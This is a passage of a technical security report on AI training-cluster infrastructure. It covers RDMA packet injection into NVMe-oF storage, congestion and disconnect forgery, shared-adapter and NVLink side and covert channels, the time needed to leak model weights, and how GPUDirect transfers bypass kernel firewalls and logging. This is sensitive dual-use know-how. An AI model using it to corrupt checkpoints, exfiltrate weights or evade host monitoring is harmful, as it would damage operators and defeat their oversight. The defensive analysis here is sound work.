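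IPsec fails against a local user for a similar reason. An administrator sets IPsec rules for a pair of network addresses, so all users of an adapter share the same protected path to another server. In a test between two ConnectX-6 Dx adapters, the sending adapter also applied valid protection to the attacker's packets. After removing the protection, the receiver could identify the connection only by the destination queue pair number.

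The local attack requires the attacker and victim to share a physical adapter without virtualization between them. The researchers consider this arrangement common in private clusters. In a training cluster, it could arise when several users' jobs run on one server or when malicious code enters through a software package. Even if one job has the whole server, the attacker may be able to inject into the operating system's storage connections.

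### False commands to remote disks

NVMe over Fabrics (NVMe-oF) lets a server use a flash drive in another machine as if the drive were local. The client sends commands and the storage machine sends responses in two-sided transfers. In a small write, usually under 4,096 bytes, the data travels with the command. For a larger write, the storage machine fetches the data from the client's memory. For a read, the storage machine writes the data into the client's memory before sending a response.

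An attacker can forge a small write without a memory key because the adapter checks keys only on one-sided requests. *NeVerMore* reports that the two most popular versions of NVMe-oF both wrote the attacker's data to the drive in tests. One version is in the Linux kernel, and the other is in the Storage Performance Development Kit (SPDK), which runs outside the kernel.

File permissions do not stop this attack. The client's file system checks whether a user may change a file, but the drive receives only instructions to write numbered blocks. If the example cluster kept checkpoints on these drives, a local user on a client server might be able to corrupt a checkpoint without permission to open it. The next training run to load that checkpoint could start from altered weights unless it checked them first.

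A single false command caused the Linux client to lose its connection. The SPDK client stayed connected but treated the response to the false command as the response to its own next command.

False responses can also corrupt a write. A client that receives one may reuse its buffer before the storage machine has finished reading from it, and the wrong data ends up on the drive.

A third attack writes false data into the client's memory while the client is waiting for a read. The client then receives the attacker's data, but the drive still holds the original, so a later inspection of the stored checkpoint would not reveal the attack.

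This attack requires a memory key and an address. SPDK makes both easier to predict because it uses one key for all its communication buffers and, by default, puts them at a fixed address. Linux makes each buffer available only briefly, at an address that varies. The researchers describe Linux as mostly resistant, and in their attack on it they assumed that the attacker had already seen recent traffic and that the client handled one request at a time.

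Their results for seven attacks, including several on the connection itself, show how much depends on the attacker's position.

| Attack | Local user, with IPsec | Root on a third machine, no IPsec | Root on a third machine, with IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| False command | Works | Works | Fails |
| False response | Works | Works | Fails |
| False data in memory | Works, but harder on Linux | Works, but harder on Linux | Fails |
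| Using up all connections | Works unless limits apply | Fails | Fails |
| False congestion notices | Fails | Works on RoCE | Fails |
| False disconnect request | Works | Works | Works |
| Invalid packet to break a connection | Works | Works | Fails |

NVMe-oF's own login procedure does not change any of these results, because it checks the client and storage machine when they connect but does not authenticate later commands. The researchers also noted that it worked only over TCP at the time. The last column does not apply to InfiniBand, because IPsec protects only IP traffic.

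### Slowing, ending and blocking connections

NeVerMore's other three classes of attack disrupt connections without changing their data. One uses forged congestion notices. When a RoCE network becomes busy, the receiving adapter can send a notice telling the sender to slow down. These notices are unprotected, and an attacker needs only the queue pair number to forge one. In the paper's test, sending 10 million forged notices over 20 seconds cut a connection's speed from 2,713 megabytes a second to 0.04.

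Another connection on the same adapter kept its speed during the attack. But in a training run, one slow connection between servers could delay all the others. The attacker needed root on their own machine to send these notices.

Another class of attack ends connections with forged disconnect requests. The connection manager, the software that usually sets up RDMA connections, accepts a disconnect request if it contains the right queue pair number and two 32-bit connection keys. It does not check which queue pair sent the request. An unprivileged user anywhere in the network who has these values can therefore end a connection between two other machines.

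The keys are easier to guess than their length suggests. The connection manager makes each key by combining one random starting value with a counter, so two recent keys usually differ by a single bit. The researchers found a pair within an hour on a machine they could log in to, making 10 million attempts a second. If the keys were random and independent, trying every pair at that rate would take about 58,000 years.

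When the adapter receives a false request, it passes a notice to the application, which trusts the notice and closes the connection. IPsec does not prevent this if the attacker can use the protected path. The InfiniBand firewall for subnet management packets does not prevent it either, because it blocks queue pair 0 and the connection manager uses queue pair 1. A program can avoid the problem by setting up its connections without the connection manager.

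In the remaining class, a local user opens connections until none are left. Linux limits TCP connections per user, but RDMA drivers had one limit for the whole system. After the researchers reached that limit, even the kernel could not open a new connection. An attacker could disconnect a remote drive and then prevent it from reconnecting. Linux lets administrators set separate limits through its RDMA controller, but the researchers found that few people used it or knew about it.

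### Fixes within RDMA

**Random identifiers.** Random queue pair numbers, sequence numbers and memory keys would make guessing much harder without adding anything to the packets. They help less when two machines share many connections, because an attacker only has to guess the identifiers for one of them. With 100 connections, the first correct guess would take about eight hours on average, compared with about 16 days for a single connection. An in-network attacker can read the identifiers even if they are random.

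**Separate protection domains.** If a server gives each client its own protection domain, a stolen memory key is useless on another client's connection. But each registration belongs to a single domain, according to RDMAmojo's *ibv_reg_mr* (2012), a guide to the function that registers memory. A server that shares a region with many clients would therefore have to register it once for each client. Separate domains do not stop NeVerMore's injection, because the false request arrives on the victim's own queue pair, which is already in the right domain.

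**Short-lived access.** A program can make memory available for one transfer and then invalidate the key, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. InfiniBand's memory windows do this by granting temporary access to part of a region the program has already registered. Predictable keys weaken this protection, and in the Linux version the researchers examined, each new key was one higher than the last.

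Granting short-lived access can be slow because registering memory takes time, so RDMAmojo advises against registering it during transfers that need a fast response. The Linux kernel has a faster method, but SPDK could not use it and kept the same registration throughout. *Patronus* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing remote-memory systems go without protection because of a common belief that detailed RDMA permissions are impractical. Its system aims to provide both protection and high performance. *OneSidedMW* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) still finds that existing systems either use memory poorly because they allocate it in large blocks, or have problems with performance, processor load, security and flexibility. Its design moves some of the memory management into the adapter.

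Virtualization can give each user a separate virtual adapter. If each adapter has its own network address that the user cannot change, the receiver's route check should reject packets from the wrong adapter. Virtual adapters still share physical hardware, so they can leak information in other ways. Operators can also put the storage connection on a network card with its own processors, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, which presents a remote drive to the server as a local one. Programs on the server then cannot access the RDMA connection, which the researchers say prevents their local attacks.

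**Checking the sender.** Adapters could refuse to create two queue pairs with the same destination. This would need only a firmware update, but the researchers warn that it could slow connection setup and let an attacker discover other users' destinations by trying them. They prefer adding the sender's queue pair number to each packet. This would add four bytes, about 0.1% of a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data, but would require changes to the standard and to the adapters at both ends. It would not stop an attacker who could forge whole packets.

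Planeta (2025) proposes CoRD, which sends RDMA operations through the operating system's kernel, so the kernel could apply security rules to each operation. Root could still change those rules. Planeta disputes the common belief that going through the kernel makes high performance impossible.

NeVerMore proposes adding cryptographic authentication codes to NVMe-oF commands and responses, with separate codes for the message and its data. The receiver could then detect a false command before carrying it out. One-sided transfers are harder to protect this way because the adapter completes them before any software can check them. The receiver would therefore have to invalidate the memory key before checking the data, or an attacker could change the data after the check.

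Encrypted versions of RDMA, including Taranov's sRDMA, would authenticate the packets. Xing and Hsu's Bedrock would check them in programmable switches. For storage, *sNVMe-oF* (2025) describes a secure version of NVMe-oF that runs on a BlueField-3 card. The prototype slowed artificial test workloads and AI training by as little as 2%.

### What has changed since the tests

Operators can already use some of these protections, but CoRD, Patronus and sNVMe-oF are research systems. Linux's NVMe-oF software made memory available only briefly when the researchers tested it, and Linux's RDMA controller can limit each user's connections. Programs can use separate protection domains on existing adapters, and cards that hide the RDMA connection from the server are sold commercially.

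The researchers reported their findings to Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before publication. The newest adapter they tested was the ConnectX-6 Dx, so their results do not show how adapters sold in 2025 and 2026 choose identifiers or handle duplicate queue pairs. Firmware can change both behaviors. But the packet format omits the sender's queue pair number, so a new adapter that uses it has the same weakness unless it adds another check.

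An operator should therefore test the adapters and firmware in its own cluster. ReDMArk's test code is public and checks for predictable memory keys, addresses and queue pair numbers. NeVerMore offered its code on request. Until an operator has test results, it is safer to assume that users who share an adapter can interfere with each other's connections, and to keep untrusted code off servers that have direct RDMA connections to checkpoint storage.

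## Interference and leakage through shared network adapters

Separate protection domains and virtual adapters keep users out of each other's memory, but every user's requests pass through the same chip. One user can slow the others by overloading that chip, and can sometimes learn what they are doing from how quickly it responds. Most requests in these attacks are valid, unlike the forged packets in NeVerMore, so the adapter accepts them.

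### What users of one adapter share

An adapter has a small amount of fast on-chip memory, about 2 megabytes on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 according to *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It caches information there about the connections and memory regions in use, and fetches the rest from host memory over PCIe when a request needs it. All users compete for this cache. *A Double-Edged Sword* attributes this competition to the makers' decision to prioritize speed and full use of the chip's memory over keeping applications apart.

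| Shared part | What it does | What happens when one user overloads it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection cache | Holds the state of active queue pairs | Other users' packets wait while the adapter fetches their state |
| Address cache | Holds memory keys and the locations of memory pages | Other users' reads and writes wait, and the delay reveals what is in the cache |
| Work queue cache | Holds the next requests to carry out | Other users' requests wait |
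| Processing pipelines | Build outgoing packets and handle incoming ones | Other users wait longer for their turn |
| Link to the switch | Carries everyone's packets | The adapter asks the switch to stop sending |

A device whose buffers are nearly full can send a pause frame, a request for the device at the other end of the link to temporarily stop transmitting. On a RoCE network, a pause stops all traffic of the same priority, whoever it belongs to.

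### What response times reveal

*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) used the delay of a cache miss to find out which data another client had read. In its scenario, a server lets clients on other machines read data in its memory. The attacker is an ordinary client who is allowed to read the same data and wants to know whether anyone else has just read a particular 4-kilobyte page.

The attacker first reads other pages until the server's adapter drops the target page's location from its cache. After a short wait, the attacker reads the target page and times the reply. A fast reply means another client read the page during the wait, which brought its location back into the cache. As with other one-sided reads, the server's software is unlikely to detect these.

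Clearing the cache by brute force took at least 262,000 reads, spread across 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory. To reduce the number of reads, the researchers tested which pages displaced which others on a ConnectX-4. They concluded that each page's location can go into one of two groups of 128 entries, so 256 well-chosen reads are enough. One round of the attack then took 57 microseconds and correctly detected whether the victim had read the page 97% of the time, in tests where the victim read it half the time.

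The attack worked about as well on a ConnectX-5. On the older ConnectX-3, fast and slow replies were harder to tell apart. The attack also worked on CloudLab, a shared research cloud, though its accuracy varied more. At the time, 129 of the cluster's 199 machines were in use. An attacker using only the normal client software was right 79% of the time against Crail, a real storage system built on RDMA.

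Pythia shows that someone has used a page, but not what the page contains or who used it. This is a limited threat to model weights. A training job generally reads all its weights at every step, so an attacker learns little from knowing that the job has just read one page.

The same delay can serve as a covert channel, through which a program without permission to send data can signal to an accomplice. The Pythia researchers reached 20 kilobits a second with a simple version. At that rate, the example model's 2 terabytes of weights would take 25 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 milliseconds. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020) describes another covert channel, in which the sender slows one bank of a third machine's main memory with bursts of RDMA reads. Dividing up the adapter's cache would not stop this, because the contention is in the third machine's memory.

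When Tsai and colleagues reported the Pythia attack to Mellanox, the company's engineers suggested giving each client a separate protection domain. Separate domains stopped the attack in a test, but with 256 of them throughput fell by 15% and delay rose by 21%. A server can also use 1-gigabyte memory pages, so that an attacker learns only which gigabyte someone has read.

### Crowding out a neighbour

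*Noisy Neighbor* tested whether one container, an isolated environment for running a program, could slow others on the same server. Each container on the server had its own virtual adapter on a shared BlueField-3. The attacker controlled a container on another machine and a decoy on the victim's server, and sent valid requests between them.

The first group of attacks, which the researchers call state saturation, fills the adapter's stores of connection and address data. In one, the attacker opened many queue pairs and sent small messages over them. The victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 Gb/s to 1.64 Gb/s, which the paper reports as a 93.9% loss, while the attacker used less than 5 Gb/s. In another, the attacker kept accessing new addresses, and the victim's average delay rose from 1.56 to 1,746 microseconds.

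The paper attributes the longer delay to misses in the adapter's cache, and reports that the miss rate rose from 14.48% to 31.07%. However, that rate comes from a Linux tool that normally counts misses in a processor's caches, so the delay is clear but the evidence for its cause is indirect.

The adapter apparently gave each queue pair an equal turn, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the bandwidth loss. Before one of the attacks, three victims with six, three and one queue pairs received 15.9, 7.96 and 2.66 Gb/s respectively, or about 2.65 Gb/s per queue pair. If turns are equal, a user can take a larger share of the bandwidth just by opening more queue pairs.

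Pipeline saturation attacks flood the parts of the adapter that process requests. Over connections that do not wait for acknowledgments, a single queue pair caused more than 22,000 pause frames, and 24 queue pairs caused up to 44,440. Over acknowledged connections, writes from one queue pair caused no pause frames, but writes from 24 caused up to 42,535. Reads never caused any. These counts show congestion on the link, but the paper does not report how much bandwidth a victim lost.

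The paper also reports that small requests create disproportionate work for the adapter, with a highest amplification figure of 23.1. It defines amplification as bytes received per byte requested, but then explains the figure as 23.1 bytes for each 8-byte request, so the amplification is either about 23-fold or about 3-fold.

*MTRDMA* repeated an earlier attack on a 100 Gb/s ConnectX-6 and found a similarly large drop in the victim's bandwidth, from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s, after a neighbour opened 100 queue pairs and sent 512-byte messages. The victim and neighbour together used only 38 Gb/s, so the link was not full. In a separate test, a neighbour that registered 16,384 small memory regions cut the victim's bandwidth by 76.3%.

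### How congestion reaches other servers

A user can also slow servers without sharing an adapter or link with them. In *LoRDMA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this by exploiting a harmful interaction between two RoCE mechanisms.

One mechanism for slowing senders is the pause frame, which acts within microseconds on a single link. The other is congestion control, which relies on the slow-down notices that NeVerMore forged. When a switch's queue grows, the switch marks packets, and the receiver of those packets sends the notices to the sender. The sender can halve its rate at each update, which takes tens of microseconds, but it speeds up again much more gradually.

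In the LoRDMA attack, several machines send a short burst through the same switch port. The port's queue fills before congestion control can slow the senders, so the switch sends pause frames to the upstream switches. Their queues then fill too, partly with packets bound for other destinations. The upstream switches mark those packets as congested, and the machines that sent them slow down even though their traffic doesn't pass through the port where the burst arrived.

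In simulation, a 1-millisecond burst stopped a 100 Gb/s flow, which then took about 60 milliseconds to recover. An attacker who repeated the burst every 60 milliseconds would halve the flow's average speed while sending less than 2 Gb/s from each machine. Monitoring that averages traffic over a second would probably miss the attack.

The researchers also tested the attack on an eight-server cluster at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Three servers ran a benchmark of NCCL, the NVIDIA library that GPUs use to exchange data in training. Bursts lasting 10 milliseconds, repeated every 110 milliseconds, slowed the four types of exchange tested by between 18.23% and 56.12%. The type that collects slices of data from all the GPUs, which some training layouts use to fetch weights, slowed the most. The researchers aimed the bursts at a server outside the benchmark, but according to their description,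 one of the servers sending the bursts was also running the benchmark. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from the bursts competing directly with benchmark traffic at that server.

The test tools sent raw packets, which normally requires root. The researchers say an attacker could also build bursts from many short transfers, because a new RoCE connection starts at full speed. They did not test InfiniBand, where devices also stop sending when the next device runs out of buffer space. Congestion can therefore spread there too, but InfiniBand's congestion control may react differently.

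### Why one slow link holds up a training run

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* that one slow worker can stall all the others, because the GPUs have to combine their gradients at every step. Developers could continue the run without the late results, but few do because it might make the model less accurate.

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, of which 8 are computation and 2 are communication. If one link runs at half speed and every exchange waits for it, communication takes 4 seconds and the step takes 12, which is 20% longer. The example cluster's 8,192 GPUs then do the work of about 6,800. If the link lost 93.9% of its speed, as in *Noisy Neighbor*, the step would take about four times the original 10 seconds.

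This assumes that the GPUs do nothing while they wait. Training software often sends one set of results while it computes the next. If all the communication could overlap with computation in this way, the half-speed link would not slow training, because 4 seconds of communication would fit within 8 seconds of computation.

Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, simulated 16 GPUs in two servers and cut the speed of one GPU's link by 50%, 75% and 88%. Each time, the GPUs' data exchanges slowed to the speed of that link. Recalculating the routes to avoid the slow link made the exchanges up to 7.1 times faster than leaving the routes unchanged. They also built a small prototype that changes routes during training.

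Ordinary faults in production have smaller effects. *Guard* (2026) reports that repairing degraded communication paths cut a training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 jobs at ByteDance and found that slow workers made 42.5% of them run at least 10% slower, but computation was the cause more often than the network.

An attacker who slows a network link could go unnoticed, because a slow link may not produce an error message. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 500 GPUs in which a degraded link slowed one group of GPUs. The first two levels of monitoring detected nothing, and the operators found the fault only by comparing how long the same operations took on different GPUs. Even an operator who found the slow link might replace a cable before suspecting another user.

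### Quotas, separate queues and dedicated adapters

*MTRDMA* sets quotas on how many queue pairs and memory regions each user can create. In a test where an attack had cut the victim's bandwidth by 94.5%, the quotas reduced the loss to 0.08%. They added about 36 microseconds to the 240 microseconds needed to create a queue pair and had almost no effect on transfers.

Quotas suit small cloud applications better than training. The total number of queue pairs has to stay below what the adapter's cache can hold, which the researchers put at 50 to 100 per port on a ConnectX-6. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) calculates that a job on 1,024 GPUs needs 192 connections per adapter, so a limit of 100 would prevent it from running. The paper treats 192 as a light load for a modern adapter, which suggests that message size and adapter model also matter.

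Users can also bypass the quotas, because the check runs inside their own programs. The researchers therefore describe their system as a way to contain damage, not a security boundary. They supplement it with Linux's RDMA controller. Users cannot bypass this controller, but it sets a single limit on the combined number of queue pairs, memory regions and other objects. A limit of 20 objects contained the attack, although the victim still lost about 30% of its bandwidth. Under the same limit, a storage program could create only 13 of the 1,000 memory regions it needed.

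An operator can give users separate queues or limit their bandwidth, but neither measure divides the adapter's caches. When *Noisy Neighbor* capped the attacker at 4 Gb/s, other containers still lost 73.4% of their bandwidth. In the *MTRDMA* tests, the victim lost more than 87% of its bandwidth under each of two research systems that share bandwidth more fairly. Separate queues in the switches would help against LoRDMA, but commercial switches have too few to give every connection its own.

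*Noisy Neighbor* proposes a defence called HT-Verbs, which would monitor each container's requests on the adapter and slow any container whose use was abnormal. It would also classify the adapter's resources as hot, warm or cold by demand, and restrict access to the busiest. The researchers have not built it, so its effectiveness and overhead are unknown.

If each job has its own adapters, other jobs cannot fill those adapters' caches. The example cluster already has one port for every GPU, so the operator can do this by assigning whole servers to jobs. Some GPUs then stand idle when a job does not need a full server. Jobs still share the switches, so LoRDMA remains possible. They also share the storage servers' adapters, where an attack like Pythia would take place.

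### When one laboratory owns the cluster

Several teams at ByteDance share a cluster, but large jobs do not share servers, and the network has spare capacity. Lin and colleagues found no slowdowns there from jobs competing for resources. However, they studied ordinary workloads, and a network with enough capacity for normal traffic may still be vulnerable to coordinated bursts.

A laboratory that runs one job per server can therefore treat per-user quotas on its compute servers as a low priority. Quotas are more useful where several users' jobs share a server, because they also protect against a faulty program that opens too many connections. Malicious code inside the training job is a different problem, because it can slow the run without attacking the adapter.

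The shared switches and storage servers need more attention. An attacker with root on a few development servers could slow a training run elsewhere on the same RoCE network. Putting development work on separate switches would prevent this, but it would require extra equipment and make it harder to move servers between jobs. If the switches must be shared, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend tracing pause frames back to the port where the congestion began, since the busiest link may not be the source. This would require monitoring at intervals of about a millisecond, and they found no existing method that did this accurately without slowing the network.

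## Memory sharing and leakage over NVLink

Over NVLink, a program on one GPU can use another GPU's memory almost as if it were local. The GPU driver decides which memory a program can reach. Where customers share the hardware, management software also sets boundaries in the switches. Even with these controls, programs can affect each other's speed, and those changes in speed can leak information.

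### How one GPU reads another's memory

A program reserves memory on one GPU, then asks the driver to let a second GPU use it. The driver adds the memory to the second GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. When the second GPU reads one of these addresses, the request and the returned data travel over NVLink, and no host processor handles the read.

An ordinary user can do all this only with memory that belongs to their own program or that another program has shared with it, so they can't simply open someone else's weights. A root user on the host controls the driver and can open them, unless confidential computing protects the GPUs.

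Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, timed memory reads on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, to find which GPU caches the data. Each GPU has an L2 cache, a fast store for recently used data. When one GPU read another's memory, the data was cached in the L2 of the GPU that owned the memory, not in the reader's L2. The researchers believe NVIDIA chose this design to avoid having to keep several copies consistent. It also lets a program fill part of a GPU's cache without running anything on that GPU.

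### NVSwitch and Fabric Manager

In the DGX-1, each GPU has direct links to only some of the others. Newer servers use NVSwitch, a switch chip that connects every GPU to every other at full NVLink speed. A server with eight B200 GPUs has two of these chips.

A privileged program called Fabric Manager sets up the NVLink connections. According to NVIDIA's guide to the program, first issued in 2019 and updated since, it configures the routes on the GPUs and joins their memory into a single fabric. In older servers it also configures the switches. Fourth-generation NVSwitches share part of their design with NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, and a version of the InfiniBand subnet manager sets their routing tables instead. Both programs run as root by default, so an attacker with root on a server that isn't divided into virtual machines controls them too.

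Cloud providers can divide a server's GPUs between customers' virtual machines. One method gives each virtual machine its own switches, which keeps customers apart but can leave NVLink links unused. For example, on an A100 server, a virtual machine with two GPUs can use only two of each GPU's 12 links.

NVIDIA recommends another method, in which Fabric Manager runs in a separate virtual machine that the provider controls. Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions and programs the switches to block access between partitions. Customers can use all their GPUs' links but cannot see or configure the switches.

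This method has changed since the H100 generation. GPUs in a customer's virtual machine now send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager, partly because some features need the switches to adapt to the customer's workload. A flaw in how Fabric Manager handles these packets could let a customer attack the program that enforces the boundary.

### Sharing memory across a rack

In a GB200 rack, the switches connect 72 GPUs in 18 servers. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that the default partition lets all these GPUs communicate. An administrator can create smaller partitions with the NMX Controller program or by logging in to a switch. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and partitions do not share NVLinks. Changing a partition disrupts running jobs, so the operator has to pause them first.

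Servers in a rack run separate operating systems, so no single driver can map GPU memory between them. The Internode Memory Exchange service (IMEX) coordinates the mapping. A program on one server exports a region of GPU memory, and a program on another imports it and maps it into its own address space. The data travels over NVLink, but the IMEX services communicate over the servers' ordinary network.

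| Boundary | What it contains | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink domain | All the GPUs that NVLink connects | Whoever installs the hardware |
| NVLink partition | A group of GPUs that may communicate | Administrator, through the controller or a switch |
| IMEX domain | Servers that may exchange memory mappings | Administrator or job launcher, by listing IP addresses |
| IMEX channel | One workload's access within an IMEX domain | Software that starts the workload |

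NVIDIA's *IMEX Service Config Options* lists authentication and encryption between IMEX services as off by default, so an attacker on the servers' network might be able to read IMEX messages or impersonate a listed server. Operators can require certificates or use a login system such as Kerberos. IMEX also has a status service that is on by default, and its replies include GPU identifiers, partition numbers and encryption settings. Administrators can configure it to withhold these details.

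NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends starting IMEX separately for each job. An example script from AWS writes a new list of servers and restarts IMEX at the start of a job, but only if the job has its servers to itself.

NVIDIA says that the job scheduler and IMEX often provide enough isolation without partitions. This is reasonable if users have no root access. But IMEX runs on the compute servers, so an attacker with root on a server can change its copy of IMEX. A provider that rents out whole servers should therefore rely on partitions, which the switches enforce.

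### What a compromised manager could change

An attacker who controls Fabric Manager or the NMX Controller could move a GPU into another customer's partition, or stop a training run by removing one of its GPUs. An attacker could also reach a rack's partitions through a switch, so the flaws that NVIDIA fixed in February 2026 in NVOS, the operating system of its NVLink switches, are relevant to NVLink as well as to the compute network.

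Moving a GPU into a partition does not by itself map the victim's memory. A program normally has to export the memory first, and the drivers at both ends have to set up the mapping. An attacker who also had root on a server in the partition would have a much stronger position because they would control one of the two drivers.

UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, relies less on its switches for security. A consortium that includes AMD and Intel published the first UALink specification in April 2025, for systems of up to 1,024 accelerators. Operators can divide these into virtual pods, much like NVLink partitions. The specification's UALinkSec feature encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators, so a compromised switch could still drop or delay traffic but should not be able to read it. NVIDIA also offers encrypted NVLink as part of confidential computing. In both cases, encryption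 hides the data but not the delays that the traffic causes.

### Reading activity from another GPU's cache

Those delays can leak information in two ways. In a side channel, an attacker learns about a victim who is not cooperating, usually by measuring how the victim's work slows the attacker's own. As with RDMA adapters, a covert channel needs a cooperating sender that already has access to the secret.

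Dutta and colleagues built both kinds on the DGX-1. Their spy program ran on one GPU and reserved memory on a second. It filled a small section of the second GPU's cache with its own data, then read the data again and timed each read. A slow read meant another program had used that section and pushed the spy's data out.

In the covert channel, a sender on the second GPU signaled a 1 by pushing the spy's data out of the cache and a 0 by doing nothing. The best result was 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% of bits wrong, using four sections of the cache. More sections increased both the speed and the errors.

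This speed may be too high. At the P100's top clock speed of roughly 1.48 GHz, each section would have to carry a bit about every 190 cycles, but the spy's reads took about 630 cycles for a 0 and 950 for a 1. If the researchers meant megabits instead of megabytes, each bit would take about 1,500 cycles, which fits their timings better.

For the first side channel, the spy watched 256 sections of the cache while one of six sample programs ran, such as matrix multiplication or vector addition. The researchers turned the pattern of slow replies into images and trained a classifier to recognize them. It identified the correct program in 99.91% of 7,200 tests.

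They also watched a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons as it learned to recognize handwritten digits. The average number of slow replies rose from 5,653 for the smallest layer to 10,197 for the largest, so the spy could tell the four sizes apart. It could also tell that training had passed through the data twice, but it learned nothing about the values of the weights.

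The researchers ran these tests on a quiet machine, and other programs would add noise. The classifier also only had to choose among six programs it had been trained on. A large language model has many layers spread over many GPUs, so working out its design would be much harder than counting the neurons in one layer.

### Reading activity from the links

In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) measured congestion on the link itself, using two V100 GPUs. The sender copied a block of data across NVLink to signal a 1 and stayed idle to signal a 0. The receiver repeatedly copied a much smaller block in the other direction, and each copy took about 2.4 times as long when the sender was active.

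The preprint gives a speed of 45.5 kilobits per second (kb/s), with 3.22% of bits wrong, while the published abstract gives 33 kb/s. Both speeds are far lower than the cache channel's, but this method does not require the programs to find matching sections of a cache.

The same delays differed between four molecular simulation programs. The evidence for this side channel is weaker than for the cache side channel, because the researchers compared the traces by eye and left a classifier for later work.

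In 2025, researchers found that NVLink also leaked information through its traffic counters, which NVIDIA let ordinary users read. An attacker could use these counters to observe some of the activity of other programs directly instead of inferring it from delays. The researchers tested a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Information leaked even between separate virtual machines. They built both covert and side channels, and reached 70.59 kb/s with a bit error rate of 4.78%.

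An operator could restrict the counters to administrators. That would not stop attacks that use timing, which the same tests also found.

### Whether newer GPUs leak

The results from the P100 and V100, which date from 2016 and 2017, do not transfer directly to a Blackwell rack. Dutta and colleagues repeated their timing measurements on V100 GPUs in a machine they call a DGX-2. They describe it as having the same direct links as the DGX-1, but NVIDIA's DGX-2 connects its GPUs through NVSwitch, so the measurements are weak evidence about NVSwitch.

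*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) gives two reasons why the cache attack may be harder on an H100. In confidential computing mode, an attacker may be unable to access the GPU's memory over NVLink. The H100 also has a 50-megabyte L2 cache, compared with 4 megabytes on the P100, so an attacker has more cache to fill and monitor.

Newer chips are not always harder to exploit. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports covert channels between two programs on the same GPU that reached 20 megabits per second on a V100, 27 on an A100 and 44 on an H100. These channels do not cross NVLink. The speed rose partly because newer GPUs have more processors that can send signals in parallel.

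NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU's memory and cache between users. Dutta and colleagues rejected it as a defence because it could not separate requests arriving from other GPUs. But according to NVIDIA's guide, a GPU in this mode cannot exchange memory over NVLink. MIG should therefore block the attack, along with the direct GPU-to-GPU transfers that large training jobs need.

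Partitions are more practical. If partitions share no links, as NVIDIA says, a program in one partition should not be able to measure congestion on another's links or access its caches. Traffic from different partitions may still pass through the same switch chips, which could cause smaller delays. Other shared hardware can leak information too. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between GPUs that uses the server's main memory instead of NVLink.

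### How long the weights would take to leak

The table shows how long each covert channel would take, ignoring errors, to move a 256-bit encryption key or one terabyte (TB) of data. One terabyte is half of the example model's weights.

| Channel | Speed | 1 TB | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote cache, Dutta and colleagues | 3.95 MB/s | 2.9 days | 8 microseconds |
| NVLink tests of 2025 | 70.59 kb/s | 3.6 years | 3.6 milliseconds |
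| NVLink congestion, preprint | 45.5 kb/s | 5.6 years | 5.6 milliseconds |
| NVLink congestion, published abstract | 33 kb/s | 7.7 years | 7.8 milliseconds |

With a bit error rate of 4.78%, even ideal error correction would use 28% of the channel's capacity and extend the 3.6 years to about five, if the errors are random. If the cache channel's speed was really in megabits rather than megabytes, it would take 23 days instead of 2.9.

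An attacker could also use several channels at once. A hundred pairs of GPUs, each sending at 4 MB/s, could move all 2 TB in less than an hour and a half. But each pair would need a sender with access to the weights and a receiver on another GPU, and the attacker would still have to get the data out of the cluster.

A sender that can read the weights and use the network does not need a covert channel, since one 400 Gb/s port could move the weights in 40 seconds. Covert channels are useful to an attacker mainly when the operator blocks or monitors every ordinary route, and they suit keys and passwords better than weights.

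NVLink leakage is a minor risk for a laboratory that gives each job its own servers, because no outsider has a GPU on the same links. The operator of a shared rack can put each customer in a separate partition and restrict access to the performance counters. Dutta and colleagues considered a general ban on accessing remote GPU memory impractical, because programs that spread a model over several GPUs depend on it.

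## Direct GPU data paths and what the host cannot see

An ordinary network transfer passes through the operating system, where security tools can block or record it. RDMA bypasses the part of the operating system where these tools work, and GPUDirect also bypasses host memory.

### Two ways to send data from a GPU

In an ordinary transfer, a program copies the data from GPU memory into host memory. It then makes a system call to the operating system's kernel to send the data over a connection. The kernel's network software divides the data into packets and checks them against the firewall's rules, and packet-capture tools can copy them. Finally, the network adapter reads the packets over PCIe and sends them.

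System-call logging can record the connection and every request to send data. Endpoint security software, which looks for malicious activity on a machine, can also inspect the data while it is in host memory.

With GPUDirect RDMA, the kernel is involved mainly in setup. The program registers a region of GPU memory with the adapter, and NVIDIA's driver pins the region, fixing its location so that another device can use it. The program also creates a queue pair and connects it. A system-call log can record these steps. If the two machines exchange connection details over an ordinary connection, the firewall and packet capture can detect that exchange too.

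To send data, the program puts a request in its queue and notifies the adapter directly. The adapter reads GPU memory through a window of PCIe addresses and sends the packets. The program makes no system call, and the packets bypass the kernel's firewall. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, so software designed for speed keeps it pinned between transfers. A log may therefore show one memory registration at the start of a job and none of the transfers over the following weeks.

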